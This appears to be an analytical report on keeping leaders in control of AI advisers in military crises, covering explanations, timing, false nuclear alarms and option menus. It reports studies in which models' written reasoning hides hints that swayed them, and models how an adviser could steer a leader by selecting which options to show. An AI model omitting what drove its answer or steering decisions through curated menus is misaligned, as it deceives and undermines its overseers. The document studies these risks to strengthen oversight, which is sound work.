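If the record cannot settle whether to believe a warning, a leader can ask the adviser for an explanation. The study closest to military practice is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. The researchers built a close replica of a real military AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints, they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations".

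Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, and describes the comparison more fully in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI system. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

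The result is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but it is less informative about understanding. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which describes the project, identifies whether people defer more to AI intelligence or to human intelligence as a key question. Someone could defer less to the AI overall and still show automation bias in the cases where it is wrong. When explanations raise approval of AI intelligence to the level of human intelligence, participants may have understood the recommendations better, or the extra detail may simply have reassured them.

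An experiment can separate the two only if it includes advice that the researchers know to be wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues did this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right about 75 per cent of the time. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People rejected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations made decisions more accurate overall, but only because people agreed more often with an adviser that was usually right.

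The same experiment tested the effect of showing that separate sources agree, as intelligence briefings often do. Some participants saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the written specifications alone, as well as its overall verdict. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether these two assessments agreed or not. Seeing them agree still made people follow the advice more, while seeing them disagree had no effect. Overall, showing the separate assessments cut the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. In intelligence work, agreement between independent sources usually strengthens a conclusion, but satellite images and intercepted messages can also agree because the neighbour staged both, and a leader may be too impressed by the agreement to consider that possibility.

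Quick feedback does not seem to solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) at the US Army's research laboratory had 320 people predict from short profiles whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Participants learned after every case whether they had been correct, feedback that a leader in a crisis does not get. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, but no style made them more accurate. In the explanation groups, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

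However, some evidence suggests that explanations can help people catch an AI's errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared visual puzzles with logic questions from the American law school admission test. In one puzzle experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37 to 50 per cent. Adding an explanation increased confidence but not accuracy. On the logic questions, explanations written by ChatGPT-5 raised accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent, well above the 60 per cent that the AI scored alone. People corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's wrong answers when they saw explanations, compared with 27.5 per cent when they saw only the answers. The groups had only 20 people each, and more than half of the AI's errors still got through, but the explanations did improve understanding.

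A likely reason for the difference is that people can check a written argument against a written question line by line. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check, and a person cannot settle what a car is worth by reading its listing. Research on cited sources is consistent with this. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises a finding by Kim and colleagues that explanations can make people rely more on a language model, while sources can help them reject its wrong answers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) observes that a fluent explanation mainly makes advice more credible to people who cannot verify it.

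A strategic assessment contains some claims that can be looked up and some that can't. An analyst can check the file if the adviser writes that no reserve units have been called up, but has nothing to check if it writes that the neighbour's president will back down when the government mobilises. An explanation that links each factual claim to its source would help a prime minister assess the first claim but not the second.

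### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can also be clear and checkable but wrong about what produced the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards one option, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint influenced it. The researchers call the model's written reasoning "faithful" if it mentions the hint.

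In an early test, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. How a model was trained mattered more than its size. When the hint suggested which answer the user wanted, models acknowledged it only 53.9 per cent of the time on average. This finding should worry a government most, because a prime minister who asks "Shouldn't we mobilise now?" may get a recommendation to mobilise that cites rail traffic and fuel depots but doesn't mention that the question influenced it.

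Using a keyword count, Young also found that models acknowledged a hint about 87.5 per cent of the time in the working they produced before answering, but only about 28.6 per cent of the time in the answer itself. Leaders read the answer, so somebody on the staff should also read the working if the developer makes it available.

These figures need some caution because they come from exam questions with planted hints, newer models may do better, and the measured rate can shift by up to 12.9 percentage points depending on how the reasoning is classified. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that a model's reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as it might when assessing a complicated crisis. It also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps producing steps long after it has settled on an answer.

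A better way for staff to find out what drove an assessment is to change the input and run the system again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, the model Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that picks a random number, and it did so in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it. When they changed the names to "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. A full investigation of this kind cost one or two dollars.

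Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI predict how changes to the input would affect the model's behaviour. For now, a government that wants to know whether a warning depends on rail traffic should remove the rail reports and rerun the forecast many times, instead of asking the adviser or looking inside it. This requires access to the exact model in use. The reruns would show whether the warning depends on rail traffic, but someone who knows the neighbour's army must judge whether it should.

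### How to test understanding

The puzzle solvers' rising confidence suggests that people are poor judges of their own understanding, so a staff would need to test it. One test could be whether a person can predict how the system will behave, which is Boardman and Butcher's condition for control. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase procedure. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses the model's answer to the changed version. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the model's explanation. Any improvement measures what the explanation added.

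Explanations that are not faithful to a model's reasoning can still be useful if they help people predict its answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that models' accounts of their own reasoning helped both people and AI judges predict the models' answers to altered yes-or-no questions. The gain depended a good deal on how the researchers altered the questions. It was also about twice as large for a weaker AI judge as for a stronger one, which could already predict more of the answers without help.

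In a second test, before seeing any results, officials write down the conditions in which they expect the adviser to fail. Testers then run the adviser in those conditions. Officials would get no credit for writing "it sometimes makes mistakes", because a prediction must be specific enough to check, such as "it will miss a build-up that moves by road at night".

The third test compares an official's confidence with their accuracy. The official reads a series of the adviser's forecasts and states the probability that each is right. The official is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the forecasts given an 80 per cent chance turn out to be right. Calibration alone is too easy a test, because if the adviser is right in three cases out of four, an official who says "75 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good forecast from a bad one. The Brier score,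 a standard measure for forecasters, helps to detect this problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the forecast was right, 0 if it was wrong), so a lower score is better. In this example, always saying "75 per cent" scores 0.1875.

A staff could combine the three tests into a pass mark like this one:

| Test | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
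| Predicting the output | Say whether a change to the situation would change the adviser's recommendation, in 20 cases of which half do | 16 correct |
| Naming failures | List in advance the conditions in which the adviser will fail | Three specific conditions, at least two of which testers confirm |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | State the probability that each of 40 forecasts is right, when 10 are wrong | A Brier score of 0.15 or less, and a probability below 50 per cent for at least 7 of the 10 wrong forecasts |

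The thresholds are a matter of judgement but not arbitrary. Someone guessing at random would get 16 or more of the 20 predictions right only about six times in a thousand. Spotting seven out of ten wrong forecasts is demanding, given that the best group in Cohen and colleagues' experiment corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. The test forecasts must also concern events whose outcomes were not in the adviser's training data, or the adviser will look more reliable than it is.

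An official could pass all these tests and still miss an omission, because every task starts from material that somebody has already selected. Staff would have to add an exercise in which the official compares the adviser's summary with the full file and finds the most important report missing from the summary. The tests also cover only situations that the testers thought of, and a deceptive neighbour will look for others. A pass should lapse whenever the developer updates the model. The third test works for forecasts, which can be checked against events, but not for a recommendation to mobilise.

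A strict pass mark would also lead a government to reject good plans whose merits only the adviser can see. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the more creative an AI's strategy is, the less commanders will be able to comprehend it. Officials could still accept a plan that nobody on the staff had thought of, because the test requires them to know the adviser's habits in general, not to predict each piece of advice, and they can examine the plan's premises and likely consequences. With a long record of success, it might be reasonable to trust even a plan whose merits they cannot see, as patients trust drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, but strategic crises do not provide that record.

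### Can the staff understand on the leader's behalf?

Presidents already rely on advice they cannot check themselves, so it seems reasonable that a leader need not understand the AI adviser, so long as the staff do. *From Reliability to Fit*, from the US Army War College, treats AI in military planning as a case of distributed cognition, in which thinking is spread across people and machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires only one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects.

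This reply is right about most of what there is to know, but it places heavy demands on the staff. The officials who brief the leader must pass the tests themselves, using the version of the adviser in use at the time. It is not enough for an engineer outside the briefing to be able to pass them. Some analysts must also work from the original reports, because a staff that reads only the adviser's summaries will miss whatever the adviser leaves out.

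Staff must then tell the leader what they know, which does not always happen. The NZ Herald reported that several officers in an Israeli intelligence division had long worried that machine learning was concealing underlying flaws, and that reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. The leaders therefore could not use what the officers understood when making decisions.

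Staff can also each know part of a problem without anyone combining the parts. An engineer may know that the adviser is weak on road movements, and an analyst may know that the neighbour has started using the roads. Unless one official has the job of combining these facts, the prime minister will hear about neither. That official also needs enough standing to tell a prime minister not to rely on the forecast.

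A leader cannot leave all of the understanding to staff. Any recommendation to mobilise involves a trade-off between protecting the border province and risking a wider war. Staff cannot settle that trade-off by testing software, so the leader has to ask how the AI adviser made it. The leader also needs to understand that a 70 per cent chance of attack means a 30 per cent chance of no attack. The staff's understanding is no help if the leader questions the adviser alone, so an official who has passed the tests should be in the room.

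## Time to deliberate

An official who has passed every test of understanding cannot help a prime minister decide once the order is signed. Time contributes to control only if it is time to deliberate, meaning time in which the decision could still change for a reason. This is often much shorter than the time between the first warning and the order. Suppose the prime minister decides at noon to mobilise and signs the order at six. The afternoon counts as deliberation if news at three that the brigades were returning to barracks would have stopped the prime minister from signing, but not if the prime minister would have signed regardless.

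At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A warning system had falsely reported a missile launch from a submarine off the Oregon coast. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". To deliberate, Odom would have needed a question that someone could answer in that time and a choice that depended on the answer.

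### Why time runs short

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of scarcity. Time is inherently scarce when physics sets the limit, as it does for a nuclear missile that reaches its target less than 30 minutes after launch. In *On the Precipice*, Peter Hays (2026), a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for hypersonic missiles or missiles fired from a submarine or from within the region.

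An organisation makes time scarce when it expects people to match a machine's pace. Amoroso and colleagues give the example of Israeli targeting in Gaza, where anonymous sources said automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said there was no time to examine a target in depth.

A government could create the same shortage of time for itself in a crisis. If the adviser revises its forecast every hour, the staff may start to meet every hour, before anyone has finished checking the previous forecast, even though the neighbour's brigades may still be ten days from attacking. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that even some nuclear decisions allow a leader days or weeks, while others allow only minutes.

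A missile's flight time is a deadline only for a government that wants to respond before the missile lands, so the time available to deliberate depends partly on policy. Hays describes three possible American policies: retaliating once sensors confirm a large attack, retaliating after the first explosions, or waiting until the attack is over. The United States deliberately does not disclose which it would follow. Waiting gives a president more time, but the attack might destroy some American missiles and kill the people who would give the order.

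Induced scarcity is easier to relieve, since a government can hold fewer meetings or hire more analysts. Amoroso and colleagues also suggest designing systems that slow people down at high-stakes decisions. Hays notes that the electronic locks on American nuclear warheads already slow the final steps before use, to give people a last chance to intervene. Competition makes it harder to slow down, because each side fears that a rival with faster systems will act first.

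### A time budget

Whether an AI adviser gives a leader more time depends on everything else that has to happen before the deadline:

**decision time = warning time − detection − assessment − checking the AI's output − consultation − sending the order**

Consultation here means getting the right people on the line and briefing them. The figures below are illustrative and describe a missile warning.

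| Minutes | Staff without AI | AI, with checking | AI, without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Detection | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Assessment | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Checking the AI's output | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Consultation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sending the order | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Left for the decision** | **7** | **6** | **10** |

The adviser saves three minutes of assessment, but checking its output takes four, so the leader has one minute less to deliberate. The leader gains time only if checking takes less time than the adviser saves, in this example less than three minutes.

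Skipping the check leaves the leader ten minutes to choose a response to an attack that nobody has confirmed.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI in nuclear warning will give people more time to decide. Even a very accurate system will occasionally report an attack that is not happening, and the consequences would be so severe that people would have to verify each warning. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, adds that verification is harder under tight deadlines when nobody can see how a model reached its output. Hays is more hopeful and thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, leaving time for more people to confer for longer. They disagree about how long the checks would take, which will differ between systems.

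Good planning can reduce the time that checking adds. If some staff check the output while others are still connecting the conference call, the four minutes of checking can happen during the six minutes of consultation. The leader then has a checked warning and ten minutes to deliberate. A government can also do some of the work in advance. Shanahan warns that decision-makers under pressure may be unable to stop and ask what part AI played in their briefings, and wants senior officers and intelligence chiefs to study this beforehand. Tests done the year before use none of the available minutes, but they cannot show whether today's warning is true.

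AI can also increase warning time. Software that detects preparations for an attack a day earlier would help a leader far more than software that shortens the assessment by three minutes.

The government has much more time to decide in the case of the neighbour's brigades. If an attack is ten days away and mobilisation takes six, it has four days. Even if checking the adviser's forecast takes a whole day and the adviser saves no time, the prime minister still has three days. In a crisis like this, the deadline doesn't justify acting on an unchecked forecast.

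### How people used their minutes in three false alarms

Computers generated several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War. These computers were much simpler than an AI adviser, but they also turned signals into a conclusion that people had to accept or reject within minutes.

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained what happened in a memorandum to President Carter, which Odom passed to Brzezinski (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Within sixty seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, had noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none,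 and the warning satellites showed no launches. Officials rejected the warning in less than six minutes.

The next year's alarm came from a faulty circuit that put 2s in place of zeros in a routine message. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and found, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers.

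The reaction to the error continued even after people recognised it. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to close the incident, which set off further procedures. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false data returned and the bomber crews started their engines again. The alert on 3 June lasted about half an hour, but little of that was time to deliberate, because people who knew there was no threat were following procedures that continued regardless.

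Strategic Air Command then changed its rule, which had required the duty officer to alert the crews at any indication of attack. Under the new instructions, the officer would in most conditions first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

That comparison was quick because the satellites and one type of radar sent their data straight to all four command posts as well as through NORAD's computers, so an officer could look at both. The two kinds of sensor also measure different things, since satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine and radar tracks the missile itself. An AI adviser that merged all this data into a single assessment would save time but remove the fastest check, unless the staff could still see the separate feeds.

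Brzezinski came close to waking the president during one of these alarms. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, later defense secretary. Odom telephoned to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation. This gave Odom time to call a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, and report that other warning systems showed no launches. The archive places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980.

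On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet bunker that checked warnings from a new satellite system. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that ground radar gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, and that the satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30. That night the satellites reported five American launches, probably because sunlight was reflecting off clouds above a missile base in Montana. Petrov distrusted the satellites and reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. Physics Today notes that the ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

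Petrov's main argument relied on knowledge he already had, so it took almost no time. It could have been wrong, since a surprise attack on a country's leaders might well begin with a few missiles. The radar was the better check because it tested whether these missiles existed. Popular accounts exaggerate how much depended on Petrov alone. Several higher command posts would also have assessed the warning, and Soviet forces would probably not have launched before nuclear explosions on their own territory.

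These cases give some grounds for confidence in human checking, but the errors were crude and the American officers had a lot of practice. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 alone on detections of possible threats to North America. A cabinet that receives an AI forecast of invasion may never have handled one before, and any errors in a well-argued forecast will not show up as impossible numbers.

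### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known claim about human review of AI recommendations comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Lavender system rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants, and at one point had reportedly marked as many as 37,000. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Realities of Algorithmic Warfare project at Utrecht University quotes the officer as adding that this was the practice "at this stage" and meant dozens of targets a day.

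The Israeli military disputed the report the day it appeared, according to The Washington Times (2024). The military said in a response quoted by The Conversation that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) sets out a fuller defence by the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan. They say that Lavender's output is only a very preliminary step, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers later review it in a "target room".

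These replies dispute how much depended on the officer's check, but they do not give a different figure for how long it took. Some analysts could also have barely examined targets despite a rule requiring them to examine each one. The 20-second figure, however, comes from one person's description of their own work, and Fortune (2024) could not verify the sources' accounts. A later +972 Magazine article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, attributes the figure to "officers" in general, which goes further than the original evidence. The NZ Herald carried a report based on more than a dozen interviews, in which some people said automation had made it easier to produce large numbers of targets quickly. This supports the account of the pace, but not the exact figure.

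Such a pace would be a choice, because an army could find the people for a longer review if it wanted one. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Reviewing them for 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly 15 weeks for 20 people working 40 hours a week. But more time might not have been enough. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* names automation bias as one likely reason for hurried checks, and an officer who already trusts the system has little reason to use the extra minutes.

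A leader deciding whether to mobilise makes one decision, not dozens a day, so the 20-second figure does not apply directly to strategic decisions. It is more relevant to the leader's staff. An analyst who has to clear 300 AI-flagged reports before a morning briefing works under similar conditions, and the leader may then deliberate for hours over reports that each took an analyst seconds to approve. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. A crisis file full of approvals could likewise make a decision look much better examined than it was.

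### What time pressure does to reliance on advice

Amoroso and colleagues use Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slower analysis to explain why people in a hurry follow a machine's advice. When people think fast, they focus on the information in front of them, ignore what is missing, and anchor on the first figure they see. An AI recommendation is in front of them and usually comes first, while the reasons to reject it take effort to find.

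Experiments fit this explanation fairly well. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (2007), Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave professional pilots problems to diagnose. Under time pressure, the pilots searched for less information and made less accurate diagnoses. Time pressure did more harm when the available information conflicted. The pilots' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's predictions of students' results and varied the time they had to make their own, from 10 to 25 seconds. People with more time were more likely to reject the AI's wrong predictions.

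Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues used logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024) and found that time pressure changed which forms of AI assistance helped most. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the assistance differently from people who did not. A government would therefore learn more from timing its own officials than from an average across other people.

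These tasks took seconds or minutes, and none of them shows that a cabinet with two hours will catch more errors than a cabinet with one. Relying more on advice under pressure can also be sensible. If a hurried official would be right 60 per cent of the time and the adviser is right 80 per cent, following the adviser gives better results on average. But an official who does so no longer catches the adviser's mistakes, and catching them was one of the main reasons for having a person decide.

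### Measuring time

Minutes per recommendation is the easiest measure to collect, and it works best as a minimum. A two-page summary of 1,000 words takes about four minutes to read, so a leader who approves it after one minute has not read it properly. A longer time is much weaker evidence of careful reading, since a document can be open without anyone reading it.

A more informative measure is the share of time that people spend on independent checks, which use information that doesn't come from the adviser. If staff spend an hour on a recommendation to mobilise, questioning the adviser for 45 minutes and reading the original reports for 15, the share is 25 per cent. Asking a second AI doesn't count if it works from the same summary.

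Both measures have the weakness that people can spend a long time confirming what they were told. An analyst can read the original reports for hours and notice only those that support the forecast, and requiring more time does not prevent this. Staff can partly remedy the problem by writing down, before they start checking, what would change their recommendation. They might agree not to mobilise if the neighbour's field hospitals have not moved by Thursday, and then count only the time they spend looking for facts of that kind. Staff could still choose conditions that they know the facts will not meet, so someone who doubts the recommendation should help to write them.

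An exercise could measure deliberation more directly. Organisers would give several comparable teams the same six-hour crisis and tell each team at a different hour that the brigades are going home. If teams that hear this in the second hour call off the mobilisation, but teams that hear it in the fourth hour go ahead, deliberation ended between those hours, even if the meeting continued.

The time needed to deliberate depends on the decision. In 1979, officers with the right displays needed about one minute to see that something was wrong. A government can list the checks that a particular decision requires, rehearse them, and compare the total time they take with the time available. If the checks take 40 minutes and the deadline leaves 15, the government will know before any crisis begins that the leader will not have time to deliberate on the adviser's advice. It can then shorten the checks,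 change the policy that sets the deadline, or keep the adviser out of that decision.

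## The ability to intervene when the adviser chooses the options

Intervening in a weapon's operation means stopping it. An AI adviser takes no action that a leader could stop, so intervening has to mean using the leader's own judgement against the advice. A leader can do this in four ways, and each requires more of the government than the one before.

| Power | Staff | Data channels | Authority |
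|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the recommendation | People who can carry on without the adviser | None beyond the recommendation | The right to refuse without proving the adviser wrong |
| Change it | Planners who can work out the cost and timing of the altered plan | The assumptions and figures behind the plan | The right to send a plan back and delay the order |
| Ask for options that the adviser left out | Planners who can draft an option from scratch | The adviser's full list, with a reason for each cut | The power to make departments supply options they dislike |
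| Decide from information the adviser did not supply | Analysts who work from the original reports | Direct lines to sensors, allies and the other capital | The right to hold the decision until those analysts have reported |

Requiring a human to approve every decision guarantees only the power to reject, which is of little use when no other plan exists. In memoir extracts published in Time's *Special Section*, Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, described presidents who receive one agreed course to approve or disapprove. A president may occasionally refuse, but doing so "leaves him with no operational alternative".

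Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* sets a higher standard. It defines freedom of choice, one of Boardman and Butcher's conditions for control, as the degree to which a user can choose from all the possible courses of action. A NATO research group turned this into a sample requirement for engineers that a system shall provide "[sufficient freedom of choice]", with the bracketed text left for each project to specify. No briefing could cover every possible option, so a project building an AI adviser has to specify how many options the leader sees and who selects them.

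### Three options out of ten

Suppose the government watching its neighbour's brigades has ten options. If the prime minister could see them all, they would rank from best to worst like this:

1. Propose that neutral observers visit the exercise
2. Telephone the other capital
3. Reinforce the border quietly
4. Wait and keep watching
5. Ask allies to send troops
6. Call up some reservists
7. Close the border
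8. Mobilise in public
9. Strike the brigades first
10. Give up the border province

Suppose a prime minister would rank ten options in order of preference, but the AI adviser shows only the last three. The prime minister picks the best of them, mobilisation, and signs the order. Mobilisation is the prime minister's eighth choice, but the prime minister never overrode the adviser, so a count of overrides would reveal no problem.

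The adviser could secure any of the top eight options in the same way, by pairing it with two that the prime minister likes less. It could not secure the ninth, which has only one option below it, or the tenth, which has none. In general, an adviser that shows *m* options out of *n* can secure any of the top *n* − *m* + 1.

This result depends on four assumptions:

- The prime minister chooses only from the options on the menu.
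- The prime minister's ranking stays the same whatever the menu contains.
- The adviser can predict that ranking.
- The adviser describes each option accurately.

The first assumption is too strong for some of these options, since a prime minister could think of making a telephone call without the adviser's help. It is more realistic for options that need staff work before anyone can propose them. Sending observers, for example, requires finding a neutral state willing to provide them. The last assumption probably understates the adviser's influence, because an adviser that misdescribed the options could get even one of the bottom two chosen.

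An adviser that picked three options at random would do far less harm. The best of the three would rank between second and third on average, and the prime minister would get the eighth choice only once in 120 times. The damage comes from selection that runs against the leader's priorities, which can happen even if the adviser has no aims of its own. Software that scores options by the chance of holding the province may favour forceful ones, and a prime minister who mainly wants to avoid war would then see mostly options from the bottom half of the list.

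If the prime minister demands three more options, and so sees six of the ten, the worst outcome the adviser can secure is the prime minister's fifth choice. A prime minister who sees all ten gets their first choice. But a leader who finds one of the original three acceptable may not realise that it is worth asking for more.

A second source helps even if it is not very good. Suppose an official adds one option, chosen at random from the seven that the adviser left out. All seven are better than mobilisation, so the outcome always improves, and on average the prime minister gets their fourth choice. The extra option gives less protection against mild steering. If the adviser had steered towards the prime minister's second choice, a random addition would be better only one time in seven.

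The second source also needs to be hard to predict. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser who must make a recommendation before knowing whether the client will also consult an AI. The adviser does best by slanting the recommendation to offset what the AI will probably say, and slants it more when the client is more likely to consult the AI. Anyone can query a widely available model and anticipate its answer, so a government that checks its adviser against such a model may receive advice already slanted to offset that answer. It is harder for the adviser to do this when the second source is an analyst with private information.

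### Agenda setting before AI

Researchers studied this kind of influence long before AI advisers existed. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (American Economic Association, 1978) grew out of a flying club's vote on which aircraft to keep. The researchers were club members with their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. Members disagreed strongly about the few hundred possible fleets still in contention. The researchers concluded that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not know how wide that range of circumstances was.

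Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, examined an official who proposes a single budget that voters can only accept or refuse. If they refuse, a fall-back budget applies. The official can obtain more when the fall-back is worse for voters. Suppose a voter's ideal school budget is $10 million, and the voter minds overspending and underspending equally. If the fall-back is $8 million, the voter will accept up to $12 million. If the fall-back is zero and the schools would close, the voter will accept up to $20 million.

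In a crisis, the fall-back is usually to wait. If the prime minister can always wait, that option takes one of the three places on every menu. As long as the prime minister ranks waiting fourth, the adviser cannot bring about anything worse than the fourth choice. But if new intelligence makes waiting look so dangerous that it drops to ninth, the adviser can offer a menu of striking first, waiting and giving up the province. The prime minister will then strike first, despite preferring seven options that are not on the menu. An adviser therefore gains influence when a crisis becomes more urgent, or merely seems to. A government can limit this influence by keeping its fall-back tolerable, for instance by stationing enough troops near the border that it can safely wait another day.

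Human staffs also steer leaders through the options they present. Kissinger wrote that a typical department places its preferred option between two absurd ones, so an ignorant leader could satisfy the department by always choosing the middle one. The Harvard Crimson reported that Nixon dreaded receiving a single compromise that he could only accept or reject. The White House therefore collected each agency's recommendations separately, but Kissinger and his staff screened them before Nixon saw them, which gave Kissinger much of the control that the agencies lost.

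In 2009, according to Bob Woodward's account in HuffPost, President Obama spent two months asking for a range of options on Afghanistan and felt that his military advisers were steering him towards sending 40,000 more troops. Vice President Biden and General James Cartwright, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, worked out an alternative with 20,000. In a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Obligatory Bob Woodward Post* (2010), Woodward writes that Cartwright's superior, Admiral Mullen, did not want to take it to the president and told Cartwright, "We're not providing that." Cartwright replied that he was not in the business of withholding options. The account rests largely on interviews with officials, who may have had reasons to present the episode in a particular way. If it is right, even a president with full authority to ask for more options depended on an officer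 who could draft one and was willing to defy his superior.

### How shortlists and drafts shift choices

People also favour the options on a shortlist even when they remain free to choose others. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, which a panel of experts had rated beforehand. Physicians who saw an AI's shortlist of two or three treatments chose a listed treatment 38.5 per cent of the time, whereas physicians without the AI chose one of the same treatments 15.6 per cent of the time. The researchers found no significant difference in this effect between good and poor shortlists.

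Physicians who saw a single recommendation coped better with bad advice. They chose one of the best treatments in 56.3 per cent of decisions, although always following the AI would have achieved only 31.8 per cent. When the recommendation was poor, they often moved to a similar treatment, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but adjusting the drugs. Physicians with a shortlist chose one of the best treatments 47.9 per cent of the time, and those without AI 47.1 per cent. Neither group differed significantly from the single-recommendation group in statistical terms, so a single recommendation may not be better than a shortlist or no advice. But the experiment counts against assuming that a leader with three options has more control than a leader with one. The power to change a recommendation seems to have been valuable here, and the physicians could use it because they saw all the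 similar treatments on a grid. A prime minister would need staff to prepare a similar overview of the alternatives.

Part of the influence may come from people anchoring on what they see first. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, found that AI summaries moved readers towards the position the summary took. Readers' attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle, but placement had no such effect on which policies they supported.

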